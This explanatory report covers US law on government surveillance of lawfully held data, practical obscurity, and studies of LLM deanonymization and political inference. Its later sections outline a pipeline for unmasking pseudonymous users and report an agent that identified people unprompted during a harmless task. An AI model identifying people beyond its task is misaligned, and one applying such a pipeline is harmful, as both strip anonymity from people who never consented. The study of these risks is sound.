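# Government use of AI for mass surveillance and the legal status of data that was once costly to gather

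## What counts as mass surveillance when the data is lawfully held?

Mass surveillance is the gathering or analysis of information about a large population without suspicion of any particular person in it. The familiar form is interception, in which a state taps telephone or internet traffic and stores it. But governments also obtain a great deal of information without interception, by running courts and tax offices, mounting cameras beside roads, reading what people publish and buying records from companies. Lawfully held data is information that a government may possess, buy or look up without breaking current law. People disagree about whether analysing it can amount to mass surveillance.

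Until recently the dispute mattered little in practice, because using the data took so much work. An official who wanted to learn everything the state could lawfully know about one citizen had to visit offices, pull files and read them, and few citizens were worth that effort. Large language models (LLMs), the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now do much of that reading. Newspapers began covering the question in early 2026, when the AI company Anthropic refused to let the US Department of Defense use Claude for mass domestic surveillance, and the department replied that such surveillance was already illegal.

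### One woman, five records

An invented case helps to distinguish the kinds of data. A woman drives to the state capital one Saturday and lawfully joins a protest. Highway cameras read her licence plate on the way there and back. A weather app on her phone logs her location all day, and its maker sells the log to a data broker, a firm that collects personal data from many sources and resells it. For years she has posted on an internet forum, under a made-up name, about politics, her work and the town where she grew up. A county courthouse keeps a paper file on her old dispute with a landlord. The tax authority has her latest return, which lists her address, employer and income.

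The court file is a public record that anyone may ask to read at the courthouse. Her forum posts are public too, though her name is not on them. The plate reads come from cameras in public places. Police use plate readers to gather evidence and identify suspects, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and the Fourth Amendment* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress.

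The phone log is commercially available information, meaning data that companies sell to any buyer, including governments. US agencies buy location data, browsing histories, financial transactions and records of app use, according to Faiza Patel of the Brennan Center for Justice in *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* (Just Security, 2026). The FBI director confirmed to Congress in March 2026 that the bureau makes such purchases (Salon, 2026).

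Her tax return is one of the records that people must give the state, like vehicle registrations and immigration forms. An agency that wants these records has to get them from another part of government. In *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026), the surveillance researcher Matthew Guariglia said the US government can already do this, as well as scrape the internet and buy data from brokers.

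The data could also include communications intercepted for foreign intelligence. If she sends even one email to a cousin in Berlin whom the National Security Agency (NSA), the US eavesdropping service, has targeted, the agency collects her side of the exchange too.

### Acquiring, combining, inferring, acting

People use the word "surveillance" for all of this and for whatever happens afterwards. The Congressional Research Service observes that it can cover anything from a wiretap to the analysis of bulk data. The term includes four different activities.

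An agency acquires data when it films the road, buys the log or pulls the file. It may then combine the records, which privacy lawyers call aggregation. The phone in the app's log spends its nights at one address, the tax return gives the name of a person at that address, and the vehicle register ties the licence plate to the same name. (The forum posts carry no name or number to match, so linking them to her takes a different technique.)

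An analyst or a model infers things from the combined file that none of the records contains, such as that she was at the protest, holds certain views and will probably turn up at the next one. In *Government AI Is Coming for Your Data*, an article for the campaign group Electronic Privacy Information Center, Scott (2026) lists religion, gun ownership, political leanings and medical details among the things that such data lets an agency guess. Finally, somebody acts on the guess. The consequences Patel describes in Just Security include extra scrutiny at the border, a place on a watchlist, the refusal of an immigration benefit and a visit from an officer.

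Distinguishing these activities makes it easier to see where errors occur and what AI changes. The inference may be false even if all five records are accurate, since she might have crossed the square that Saturday on her way to a shop. Cameras, brokers and tax offices gathered data in bulk long before LLMs existed. LLMs mostly reduce the work of combining data and drawing inferences from it, whereas US law mostly regulates how data is acquired.

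### The Fourth Amendment and the meaning of "search"

The main constitutional limit is the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable government searches and seizures of people's "persons, houses, papers, and effects." In *The Fourth Amendment*, the law professors Friedman and Kerr trace the amendment to the general warrants of eighteenth-century Britain, which let the Crown's messengers search without any cause to believe someone had committed an offence. The remedy was to make officials justify a search to a judge beforehand.

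A warrant is a judge's permission to search. To get one, police must show probable cause and describe specifically what they want to search. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), the Supreme Court restated probable cause as a "fair probability" that police will find evidence of a crime. There are many exceptions to the warrant requirement. For example, police may search cars, detain people on the street and act in emergencies without a warrant. Friedman and Kerr say that in practice police rarely obtain one.

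These rules apply only if officials have carried out a "search" in the legal sense. An officer who watches a crowd in Times Square has not searched anyone. Courts at first asked whether officials had physically intruded on private property, but *Katz v. United States* changed that test. Federal agents suspected Charles Katz of passing gambling information to clients in other states. According to the National Constitution Center's *Katz v. United States (1967)*, an edited text of the opinions, they attached a listening device to the outside of a public phone booth and recorded what he said inside. Although the device never penetrated the booth, the Supreme Court (1967) held that this was a search, and that the agents needed a warrant even if their eavesdropping was narrow enough for a judge to have approved it.

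Courts use a test from Justice John Harlan's separate opinion in the case. They ask whether the person actually expected privacy and whether society is prepared to recognize that expectation as reasonable. If both are true, a government intrusion on that expectation generally counts as a search.

The *Katz* majority also left unprotected whatever a person "knowingly exposes to the public", which is the limit that matters most for lawfully held data. Licence plates are an example. The Congressional Research Service found that federal courts have generally rejected challenges to plate readers, typically reasoning that nobody has a protected privacy interest in a plate on open display.

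The *Katz* test has had critics from the beginning. Justice Hugo Black objected in 1967 that a conversation is not a thing anyone can search or seize. The majority in *Chatrie* kept the test. Justice Neil Gorsuch agreed with the result but argued that the test has no basis in the Constitution's text. He would instead ask whether the records are the person's own "papers" or "effects".

### The third-party doctrine

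People have told companies much of what they consider private. The rule for such information comes from two 1970s cases, one involving whiskey and the other a robbery.

In January 1973, a fire in a Georgia warehouse rented to Mitch Miller exposed a distillery and untaxed whiskey. Treasury agents subpoenaed his two banks, which handed over copies of his cheques, deposit slips and statements without telling him. A subpoena is a demand for documents that, unlike a warrant, needs no judge's prior approval. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), a majority of the Supreme Court held that Miller had no Fourth Amendment interest in these papers. They were the banks' own business records, and a customer "takes the risk" that a bank will pass on what he reveals to it, even if he reveals it only for a limited purpose.

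The Supreme Court extended this reasoning to telephones in *Smith v. Maryland* (1979). A woman in Baltimore began to get threatening calls from the man who had robbed her. Without a warrant, the police asked the telephone company to install a pen register, which records the numbers dialled from a line but not the conversation. It recorded a call to her from Smith's home. The majority reasoned that callers know they must give the company the number, and so accept the risk that the company will give it to the police. Smith conceded that he would have had no claim if a human operator had connected the call, and the majority declined to reach a different result "because the telephone company has decided to automate". The remark concerned switchboards, but it was an early refusal to treat the move from human to machine processing as constitutionally significant.

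Together the two decisions make up the third-party doctrine, under which people generally lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they voluntarily give to a company. Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting in *Smith*, argued that people who cannot do without a telephone have not meaningfully chosen to run a risk. He added that privacy is not something people have "absolutely or not at all", so telling the phone company a number for billing is not the same as telling the police. He also warned that if privacy depends on the risks people know about, the government could shrink it merely by announcing that it will monitor more.

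The *Miller* majority included a reservation in a footnote, noting that the agents had used narrowly directed subpoenas and that the case did not involve a wide-ranging inquiry into intimate matters at officials' unreviewed discretion. *Miller* and *Smith* each grew out of the investigation of one suspect, but the rule came to reach much further. Thompson (2014) wrote in *The Fourth Amendment Third-Party Doctrine* that it opened a vast amount of information to the government, including the websites people visit. The Supreme Court has since held, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018) and in *Chatrie*, that the doctrine does not cover the phone location histories that police demand from companies, but it left *Miller* and *Smith* standing for bank records and dialled numbers.

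### Why so much depends on acquisition

In all of these cases, the judges examined the moment when officials obtained the information. In *Chatrie*, the Supreme Court repeated an old maxim that a search is "good or bad when it starts". The maxim protects people because police cannot excuse an unlawful search by pointing to what it turned up. But if the acquisition was not a search, a court applying these cases generally has nothing further to examine when the agency later matches the data against other files or uses a model to draw inferences from it. The judges did consider what data can reveal, and the *Chatrie* majority dwelt on visits to psychiatrists and political rallies, but they treated this as a reason for calling the acquisition a search.

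The usual remedy has the same limitation. Courts may exclude evidence that police obtained unlawfully, which helps a defendant at a criminal trial but not someone whom border officers question because of a model's uncertain inference, since that person has no trial.

Some rules apply after data is collected. Intelligence agencies handle intercepted communications under minimization rules, which limit how long they may keep the data, hide Americans' names in reports and restrict queries (searches of data the government already holds). Patel, in Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), calls these rules weak and full of exceptions even without considering LLMs.

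Under the government's reading, the Fourth Amendment does not prevent it from obtaining any of the protester's five records. Her license plate and posts were visible to anyone, and the court file is public. She filed the tax return herself, as the law required, and statutes govern who else in government may see it. Only the phone log is seriously disputed. Police would need a warrant to demand it from a company, but agencies maintain that they can buy it without one.

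### The dispute over "mass domestic surveillance"

The Pentagon's chief technology officer argued that the military's AI contracts needed no special restriction because law and policy already bar mass surveillance of Americans. Whether that is reassuring depends on what counts as mass surveillance. Patel writes in Just Security that the government excludes its purchases of commercial data because it compels nobody to hand anything over. It also excludes foreign intelligence programmes, even those that sweep in Americans' messages, because their targets are not Americans. Patel would count any gathering and analysis of information about Americans on a vast scale, however the agency obtained it. Scott likewise treats purchases and "incidental" interception as two loopholes in a single protection.

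Owen Daniels of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought it unlikely that the Pentagon wanted Anthropic's model for mass surveillance, given the restrictions in US law. But this is a judgement about the Pentagon's intentions, and it relies on the same restrictions whose scope is in question.

The official definition follows a distinction in American law between forcing a company to hand over records and doing business with it. But it is an odd account of what surveillance is, because if one agency forced a company to hand over logs of a million people's movements and another agency bought identical logs, only the first would be conducting surveillance.

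Judging by outcome risks classing routine tax collection as mass surveillance. A tax office collects and analyses information about nearly every adult without suspecting any of them, yet few people would call this mass surveillance. Patel's test therefore needs to consider the purpose of the analysis. Checking the woman's return against her employer's figures is tax administration, but matching everyone's returns to the phones at a protest is not, even though the agency has acquired no new tax records.

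Both sides are arguing about the surveillance of Americans. Irion, in *AI Firms Can Limit Military Surveillance of Americans. What About Everyone Else?*, objects to the word "domestic" for this reason. A ban on mass domestic surveillance does not protect people outside the United States, however the argument over data purchases is resolved.

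## What is practical obscurity?

Practical obscurity is the protection information has when no rule makes it secret but finding or combining it takes a lot of effort. For example, a stranger who wanted to read the file on the protester's old dispute with her landlord would have to suspect that it existed, work out which courthouse held it, and go there. The phrase entered American law in a case about a journalist's request for a criminal record, though the ruling protects less than its language suggests.

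### The request for Charles Medico's record

In 1978 the CBS reporter Robert Schakne and the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press asked the FBI for the criminal records of the four Medico brothers. Pennsylvania's crime commission had identified the family's company as a legitimate business dominated by organised crime, and the company had won defence contracts, allegedly through an improper arrangement with a congressman. As the U.S. Supreme Court's *U.S. Dept. of Justice v. Reporters Committee* (1989) recounts, the FBI released the records of three brothers after they died, but refused to release any record of the fourth, Charles, while he was alive. The Justice Department said it had no record of financial crimes by him and would not confirm or deny whether it had records of other crimes.

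The document at issue was a "rap sheet", the FBI's list of one person's arrests, charges, convictions and prison terms. The bureau had more than 24 million of them, compiled from reports that state and local police sent in voluntarily. It normally kept each one until the subject turned 80. The journalists asked only for matters of public record. They argued that Medico had almost no privacy left in events that courts and police had already disclosed, and a federal appeals court largely agreed.

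All nine justices ruled against them. The Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) requires federal agencies to release records on request unless an exemption applies. One exemption covers law enforcement records whose release could reasonably be expected to invade someone's privacy without justification, so the justices had to weigh Medico's privacy against the public's interest in the record.

On privacy, Justice John Paul Stevens saw "a vast difference" between a computerized summary in one place and the papers that might be found by searching courthouses, county archives and police stations across the country. If the summaries had been freely available, he reasoned, nobody would have needed FOIA to get them. He noted that 47 states restricted access to criminal-history summaries even though the separate events in them were public. He also thought time mattered because a computer preserves what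 people would otherwise forget. In an earlier case about Air Force cadets, the justices had recognized a privacy interest in misconduct that colleagues might since have "wholly forgotten", even though the academy had posted summaries of disciplinary cases on 40 noticeboards. Stevens thought an ordinary citizen's privacy interest in old arrests was at least as strong.

Stevens gave the public interest little weight because he defined it narrowly. He wrote that FOIA exists to show citizens what their government is doing, and Medico's arrests would reveal nothing directly about the conduct of the congressman or the Defense Department. The FBI also could not make an exception for reporters. Every requester has the same rights under the Act, so a neighbour, an employer or a landlord could obtain any record released to CBS.

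Stevens then went beyond Medico's case and held that requests for private citizens' rap sheets fail as a category, without weighing individual circumstances. Justice Harry Blackmun, joined by Justice William Brennan, accepted the result but not the blanket rule. He argued that a candidate for Congress convicted of tax fraud five years earlier could hardly object if voters learned of it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Reporters Committee Decided Broadly* (1989) called the decision a "strikingly broad victory for the Government".

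### Protection from the public only

The victory was broad under FOIA, but it has little to do with surveillance. Stevens was interpreting a statute, and he said in a footnote that privacy under FOIA is a different question from privacy under the Constitution. He cited a case in which the justices found no constitutional privacy right at stake when police publicized the name of a man arrested for shoplifting but never tried. He also discussed *Whalen v. Roe* (1977), in which the justices acknowledged that central computer files threaten privacy but upheld the one New York kept of everyone who obtained certain prescription drugs.

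The decision also left the FBI free to keep compiling and using rap sheets. They were used mainly to help catch and prosecute offenders, and judges consulted them when sentencing. Congress had also authorized their release to banks, licensing officials and the nuclear industry. Stevens treated this restricted access as evidence that the records were private, because under the dictionary definition he used, information can be private if only a particular group may use it. Police forces across the country could therefore still see any records the FBI held on Medico, even though reporters could not.

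If an agency assembled the protester's five records into one file, it could cite *Reporters Committee* to support refusing to give the file to a newspaper, but the case would not help her object to the agency having made the file.

The ruling does not restrict private compilers either. Soon after the decision, the FOIA specialist Harry Hammitt pointed out that a news organisation could send reporters to courthouses around the country, copy the public records and build a searchable database of criminal histories without legally invading anyone's privacy (quoted in Davis, 2001, *Electronic Access to Information and the Privacy Paradox*). A data broker could do the same and sell the result to the government.

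### Secret, confidential, anonymous, obscure

People often use "secret," "confidential" and "anonymous" interchangeably, but each describes a different kind of protection. The protester's vote is secret because nobody else knows it. Her tax return is confidential because the officials who have seen it may not share it freely. Her forum posts are anonymous. The court file has none of these protections and is just hard to find.

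Confidentiality and obscurity also fail in different ways. Someone who breaks a confidence has broken a rule, and the person whose information was disclosed may be able to complain. Information usually stops being obscure without anyone doing anything wrong, such as when a clerk buys a scanner or a company improves its search engine.

Medico's rap sheet combined two of these. The arrests and convictions that such a sheet lists were obscure because they were scattered through local files, though anyone could in principle consult them. The sheet itself was confidential because the Justice Department had long restricted it to official use. Stevens treated the obscurity of the individual records as a reason to keep the compilation confidential. That reasoning works only if someone holds the compilation and can refuse to release it.

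American courts have more often treated information as either private or public. The privacy scholar Daniel Solove calls this the "secrecy paradigm", in which a fact loses its protection once a person discloses it to anyone. The third-party doctrine and the *Katz* majority's remark about what people knowingly expose to the public reflect much the same view.

### Obscurity as a cost

The law professor Woodrow Hartzog and the philosopher Evan Selinger developed the phrase into a general theory in *Surveillance as Loss of Obscurity* (2015). They hold that information is "to some degree, safe" when it is hard to obtain or understand, because if learning something takes time, money or skill, only people who think it is worth it will try. Obscurity therefore comes in degrees. It lowers the odds that someone will find a fact, but a sufficiently determined person can still find it.

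For online information, they use four factors from earlier work by Hartzog and Frederic Stutzman: whether people can find the information through a search, reach it without a password or some other barrier, tell whom it concerns, and understand it. If people can't do one of these things, the information is to that extent obscure. Anonymity is therefore one form of obscurity, although other scholars, among them Jeffrey Skopek, think the law goes wrong by confusing anonymity with privacy.

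Hartzog and Selinger argue that most disputes over government surveillance are about how easily officials can learn something, and only rarely about whether they may ever learn it. On this view, a warrant requirement makes surveillance harder because police must take the time to persuade a judge, and encryption also makes it harder. The aim is to keep surveillance "hard but possible".

Practical obscurity matters more for populations than for individuals. If, hypothetically, an official needs two hours to find and read one person's court file, checking a million people would take two million hours, or about a thousand officials working full time for a year. The time needed per file barely slows an investigation of one person but rules out investigating everybody, even without a law against it.

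Harry Surden, a legal scholar whose work Hartzog and Selinger draw on, warns that societies come to rely on the expense and difficulty of gathering data in place of laws. When technology removes one of these obstacles, people lose a protection they had counted on, although nobody voted to take it away.

There are objections to the theory. Anita Allen wrote in 2011 that *Reporters Committee* was "a kind of swan song", because search engines and electronic records were about to make practical obscurity a memory. That is a forecast about costs, and Hartzog and Selinger could accept much of it while still wanting new costs put in place of the old ones. A harder problem is that the theory, which they themselves call descriptive, does not settle which costs are worth restoring. Two hours at a courthouse deter a nosy neighbour, but also a tenant who wants to know whether a landlord has a history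 of keeping deposits. And a stalker may be more willing to make the trip than either of them. (Whether a fall in cost should change constitutional law is a further question, which judges have had to face in cases about tracking.)

Another critic, Alan Raul, objected to privacy rules that depend on how information is stored rather than on its nature. His complaint is reasonable, because if the protester's court file is harmless on paper, it is hard to see why the same words should become sensitive on a screen.

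### The court file in four forms

While the file sits on a courthouse shelf, anyone can read it, but it won't appear in search results. Its readers will mostly be people who already know about the case, such as the landlord, the lawyers and perhaps a reporter who was in court that day. Ardia points out in *Privacy and Court Records* that court files can contain highly sensitive material, including social security numbers and the names of sexual assault victims. The need to travel to the courthouse often kept such details from spreading.

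Suppose the clerk scans the file and puts the images online. Someone who already has the case number no longer has to travel to read it. This does little for someone who doesn't know there was a case, because images of pages are no easier to search than the paper. If the court scans a million files and numbers them by date, people can browse them from home, but they still have to look through the files to find a case they don't know about.

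Records are much easier to find when they are indexed by name. At the 1988 oral argument in the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee*, the government's lawyer, Roy Englert, said that local arrest records generally were not. They were police blotters, useful only to someone who knew the exact date to look up. One of the justices said of a record not kept by name, "Nobody can find it." Englert said the point of the FBI's system was to let police start from a name or a set of fingerprints.

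With an index, a landlord can check every applicant for a flat and find the protester's case without already suspecting that it exists. But the entry might give only the parties, a date and the type of claim, and it might concern another woman with the same name. Stevens mentioned that rap sheets sometimes included information about people with similar names. Somebody must read the file to learn, for example, that she withheld her rent because damp had made her son ill, and few people will do that for every applicant.

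A language model removes most of this remaining work. It can read the scanned pages and summarize the dispute in a few seconds, then do the same for every other file in the building. An official would also no longer need a name to start from. They could ask for all tenants in the county who mentioned an illness or belonged to a tenants' union, and get a list of people nobody had previously had a reason to look up. AI agents can already compile information this way on the open web, and Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) found in *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling* that they matched professional investigators at one-eighteenth of the cost.

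The file contains the same words in all four forms, and it is legally a public record in each. The forms differ in who can realistically read the file and how many other files they can read along with it. This seems enough to answer Raul, because the harm a record can do depends partly on who is likely to see it.

The last form also weakens the distinction that Stevens drew. In 1989 a compilation was built beforehand, at public expense, and the FBI could decline to release it. A model with access to the separate files can write one on request. If the files are all online, withholding a central summary protects very little. Courts still control the earlier steps, since a model cannot read a paper file that nobody has scanned, and they can limit who searches or downloads files in bulk. Some courts have imposed such limits, and journalists have fought them.

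### Does obscurity hide public business?

Journalists object that the difficulty of gathering records protects officials from scrutiny as well as protesters from strangers. The losing side's magazine, The News Media & The Law, made this argument in *Out of sight, out of bounds* (2009). Anyone who wants a federal record about a living person must now show that it would reveal something about the government, which is difficult to do before seeing the record. The Associated Press could not show this, so it failed to obtain the clemency petition of John Walker Lindh, an American convicted of aiding the Taliban. In another case, an appeals court refused a man documents he had received years earlier under the Freedom of Information Act, partly because he had not shown that they were still freely available.

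Open-government advocates also reject Stevens's premise that arrests reveal nothing about the government. An arrest is a government act, and a series of arrests that never lead to prosecution may be the best evidence of how police and prosecutors are using their powers.

This last argument is persuasive, but mainly against the narrow definition of public interest. A court could abandon that definition and still distinguish scattered records from compiled ones. Davis's evidence supports this reading. He examined more than 60 lower-court opinions that relied on *Reporters Committee* and found that judges almost always withheld records that named individuals. He also observed that they seldom discussed practical obscurity. They relied instead on Stevens's account of FOIA's purpose.

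The complaint about obscurity itself is stronger in the state courts. Girdner (2025), in *Relativity*, an opinion article for the legal news agency Courthouse News, describes "practical obscurity" as a slogan that court clerks adopted when filings went electronic. In his account, it served as a pretext for delaying access to new cases, restricting opening hours and reserving online access for lawyers and officials. He says that paper files were never obscure to the press, since reporters used to look through new cases as they crossed the clerk's counter. Girdner is hardly neutral, as his organisation has spent millions of dollars fighting these restrictions, but his point about paper is good. A file can be obscure to most of the county but familiar to a reporter who visits every day, and a new rule justified as preserving that obscurity may also take away the reporter's access.

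Police have used privacy in much cruder ways. Koningisor's *Coopting Privacy* gives the example of Daniel Prude, who died of his injuries after officers in Rochester, New York, hooded and restrained him in March 2020. When his family asked for the body camera footage, a city lawyer wrote "Can we deny/delay?" Officials then told the family that releasing the video would violate Prude's own medical privacy. They demanded a signed release under a health privacy law that does not apply to police, and later admitted they had known they did not need it.

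The Rochester episode shows that officials will cite a privacy rule to conceal their own conduct, even when the rule plainly does not apply. A vague new rule about "aggregation" would give them another one to cite. But the episode is not evidence against limiting compilation, because nobody in Rochester was worried about it.

The usual reply to the press is that limiting compilation can leave every individual record open. In 2004, Utah's Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's courts, conceded that protecting a collection of public records looks odd when each record is public, but thought that keeping them in separate units preserved a balance between access and "at least minimal personal privacy". It still recommended online access. Hartzog and Selinger make a similar point about Europe's "right to be forgotten", under which a search engine may have to remove a link while the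 original page stays online.

In Virginia, the public can read civil court files for free on courthouse terminals, but only Virginia lawyers and selected government agencies can use the online portal (Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press, *Courthouse News Service v. Smith*, 2023). Courthouse News sued for online access, partly to save its reporters travel and waiting time (Placke, 2025). It lost in January 2025, when a federal appeals court treated the restriction as a rule about the time, place and manner of access, which needs to survive only "relaxed scrutiny" (Bloomberg Law, *Courthouse News Loses Bid for Remote Virginia State Court Access*, 2025).

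Virginia also bars portal users from passing on the data they obtain. News publishers have challenged that ban separately, and their lawyer called it a restriction on speech about publicly accessible records, Courthouse News reported. If the argument succeeds, states will find it much harder to stop people from compiling records they may lawfully read.

Even a lawful limit of this kind makes some useful reporting harder. To find out whether a county's judges favour one large landlord, a reporter needs hundreds of files, and reading them one by one at a terminal may take longer than any newspaper will pay for. Courts could release the files in bulk with the names removed, much as the justices in the Air Force case approved releasing disciplinary summaries without the cadets' names. But Stevens warned that readers can often identify people from the details that remain.

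The Virginia rule also makes court files easier for officials to read than for reporters, an odd result for anyone worried about surveillance. In Prince William County, the portal had about 551 subscribers, about 274 of them private and the rest governmental, according to the Fourth Circuit (2025), the appeals court that decided the case. An official with a subscription can read the protester's file from a desk, but a reporter there has to drive to the courthouse. Koningisor finds the same pattern throughout American privacy law, which restricts what the public may learn from police files far more than what police may collect. A rule limiting how agencies compile court records would not change reporters' access, so the press objection is no reason to oppose one.

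## What can AI extract from such data, at what cost and with what errors?

Software has joined records on shared identifiers for decades, but it could do little with text like the protester's forum posts. For a few dollars, language models can read those posts, guess the writer's politics, job and health, and sometimes identify her. They also sometimes name the wrong person. An error rate that an investigator with one suspect could tolerate becomes a serious problem when an agency runs the same model over a whole population.

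### Matching fields and reading text

Older systems link records through a shared column, such as an address. Patel writes in Just Security that US Immigration and Customs Enforcement used a Palantir tool of this kind, FALCON-SA, to find connections across government and commercial databases. Analysts first had to sort the information into categories. Transcripts and forum posts have no columns, so a person had to read them.

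Records can be matched without names. In 2008 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov linked anonymous film ratings released by Netflix to public profiles on the film site IMDb. Their program looked for a profile that gave similar ratings to the same films at about the same time, and gave more weight to obscure films than to popular ones. Working out the real identity behind a pseudonymous or redacted record in this way is called deanonymization. But their method needed a tidy table of films, star ratings and dates, and experts to write a matching formula for it.

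*From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (Ko, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) compared that method with AI agents on the same Netflix data. Each trial had a pool of 1,000 anonymous users and a handful of ratings from one of them, with errors added to the stars and dates. Given eight ratings, the old method identified the right user about 98% of the time and GPT-5 did so 99% of the time. Given only two, the old method was right 56% to 60% of the time, depending on its settings, compared with 79% for GPT-5 and 53% for Claude 4.5. So a language model adds little accuracy on a clean table with plenty of overlap, but it does save the expert's work, since the agents had only general instructions in plain English.

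Free text makes more of a difference. In 2006 the internet company AOL released its users' search histories without their names. Ko and colleagues chose 40 histories that kept returning to the same places, jobs or hobbies, leaving out people who had searched for themselves. They gave the histories to an agent that could browse the web, without telling it which clues to look for. For 10 of the 40, the agent produced a name that the researchers could confirm from public evidence. Because of how the histories were selected, one in four is not the rate for ordinary users.

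As with the courthouse files, an official can start from a question instead of a name, and the question can be about the future. According to Patel, an analyst with an LLM could ask who in a dataset is likely to organise an anti-abortion rally or join a protest against immigration enforcement. The model will probably return a list, but that doesn't mean the list is accurate.

### Putting a name to a pseudonym

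Lermen, Swanson and colleagues built an agent that searches the open web and a pipeline that compares two large sets of profiles (*Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, 2026).

To test the agent, they gathered 338 users of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, whose public profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They used the links to check the agent's answers. A model summarised each user's posts and removed names, web addresses, account handles and anything else that a simple search would have traced to the user. The agent then tried to identify the person from the summary.

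The AI correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%), named the wrong person 25 times, and gave no name in nearly all the other cases. Its precision, the share of its answers that were right, was 90%. It did less well on two small groups of Reddit users, identifying 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision and 9 of 36 people from a careers forum at 90%. The researchers spent between $1 and $4 on each profile.

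All of these people had disclosed their identities, which the researchers then hid. The researchers also tried the agent on people who had been promised some anonymity. Anthropic had published partly redacted interviews with 125 scientists about their use of AI, and 33 of them had discussed their past research. The agent produced names for 11 of the 33. After checking by hand, the researchers judged 9 of these correct, but without an answer key they could not be certain.

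Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their edited Hacker News profiles were "much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts". People who link to LinkedIn are not hiding, and they probably mention employers and projects that more careful people would leave out. Lermen and colleagues argue that this inflates the number of people found but not the rate of wrong guesses, because a well-calibrated attacker has no reason to guess wrong more often on an average profile. The claim about wrong guesses is less convincing for the agent. An average person may have left nothing on the web that would identify them, and then any name the agent gives is wrong. The test cannot show how often that would happen, because all 338 people in it had LinkedIn pages.

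### Extract, search, reason, calibrate

The matching pipeline starts from the other end. The researchers took 987 LinkedIn profiles and looked for the same people's accounts among about 89,000 Hacker News users. An official who knew the protester's name and wanted to find her forum posts would face a similar task. The pipeline has four stages:

1. **Extract.** A model reads everything a user has written and condenses it into a short biography, with details such as jobs, places and interests.
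2. **Search.** Another model turns each biography into an embedding, a list of numbers arranged so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. A program picks the 100 accounts whose numbers are closest to those of the LinkedIn profile.
3. **Reason.** A cheap model reads the 100 candidates and chooses the likeliest, or none. A stronger model then examines the chosen pair.
4. **Calibrate.** The stronger model gives a confidence score, and the researchers accept only matches above a threshold. A higher threshold means fewer wrong matches but more missed ones.

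Recall is the share of findable people that the system finds. With the threshold set so that 99% of accepted matches were right, recall was 0.1% for an adaptation of the Netflix method, 4.4% for extraction and search alone, and 45.1% for the full pipeline. The Netflix method was badly suited to the job because the researchers had to reduce each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes before running it. This poor fit is also why pseudonymous forum users had been fairly safe from the method.

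People who have written more are much easier to match. In another test, the researchers split Reddit users' film discussions in two and tried to rejoin the halves. At 90% precision, they matched 3% of users who had mentioned a single film in both halves, but 48% of those who had mentioned ten or more. They also split users' general comments into an earlier and a later set, a year apart. Even so, the strongest version of their method matched about a third of the users at 99% precision.

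People are somewhat harder to identify in larger groups. At 90% precision, the LinkedIn pipeline found 68% of its targets among 1,000 accounts and 55% among 89,000. The researchers extrapolate to 27% among 100 million accounts, but that is about a thousand times more accounts than they tested. Other work suggests that success falls faster when the clues are weaker. *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (2026), which matched anonymous chatbot conversations to their authors by similarity alone, reports success for 50% to 75% of users in a group of about 30, but for at most 10% in groups of 500 to 1,500.

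### Newer models and less convenient people

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, tested more recent models. They had a model write 822 interviews about AI at work, each based on the public biography of a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. They then removed the direct identifiers. The five best set-ups named the right person in 47% to 48% of the interviews. Two of them used models that anyone can download, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, so no AI company could refuse a request to identify someone this way.

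AI models have quickly become better at identifying people from interviews. On 143 interviews in which at least one set-up had already identified the person, GPT-4.1 Mini, a small model from April 2025, used web search to identify 42% of the people. GPT-5.6 Terra, from July 2026, identified 95%.

The figure for real interviews is much lower. Wen and Li could verify only 43 matches, or 3.4%, among the 1,250 interviews Anthropic had released with scientists, creative workers and people in other jobs. The gap arises partly because people who invite questions from strangers on Reddit tend to have websites and press coverage, and partly because the real interviews have no answer key, so a correct match that nobody can verify does not count. Neither figure is an estimate for the general population.

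Finding the right page was the main obstacle. When a search returned a page naming the person, the models identified them 91% of the time, but even the best set-up found such a page for only 53% of the interviews. This limit might matter less to a government than to a researcher. The protester may have no website, but her tax return gives her employer and address, and an official who could search tax returns would have a list of candidates that the open web lacks. None of these experiments included such records, so they do not measure what a state could do with its own files.

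Deleting names does not protect people very well either. Wen and Li ran standard name-masking software over the 143 interviews, and at least one model still identified the person in 85% of them. Ordinary phrasing, such as a job description next to a project and a span of years, often revealed who the person was. Replacing true details with false ones worked better, cutting average identification accuracy from 75% to 34%, but it made the interviews untrue. These results are a reason to doubt any privacy rule that relies mainly on hiding names. The intelligence agencies' minimization rules rely partly on this method.

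An AI agent may even identify someone when the analyst hasn't asked it to. Ko and colleagues gave agents pairs of invented datasets, one anonymous and one with names, and asked them to do a harmless analytical task. Claude 4.5 linked the right individual in 16 of 20 cases.

### Guessing politics, health and class

An agency may not need names to learn what kind of people use a forum, and if it already has a name, it may want to know what that person believes. In *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tested whether models could tell Republicans from Democrats by what people wrote about other subjects. They used 3,511 members of a debating site who had stated their party, and about 2,000 Reddit users whom they labelled by their activity in a conservative or a Democratic forum, leaving out the comments from those two forums.

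From non-political writing alone, GPT-4o scored 0.80 on Reddit and 0.69 on the debating site. (The score, called F1, combines precision and recall, and random guessing would earn about 0.5.) On Reddit it scored only 0.61 when it judged one batch of a user's comments at a time. Combining its most confident guesses about the same person raised the score to 0.80. This is an example of aggregation, because each batch revealed little on its own. Comments about religion and economics were much more revealing than those about sport and fashion. Mentions of Tesla or Taylor Swift also helped.

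GPT-4o is an old model, and a current one may well do better. The test was also easy in some respects, because everyone in it belonged to one of two camps of almost equal size and had been willing to signal which one. Lee and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to people who keep their politics to themselves, or to other countries.

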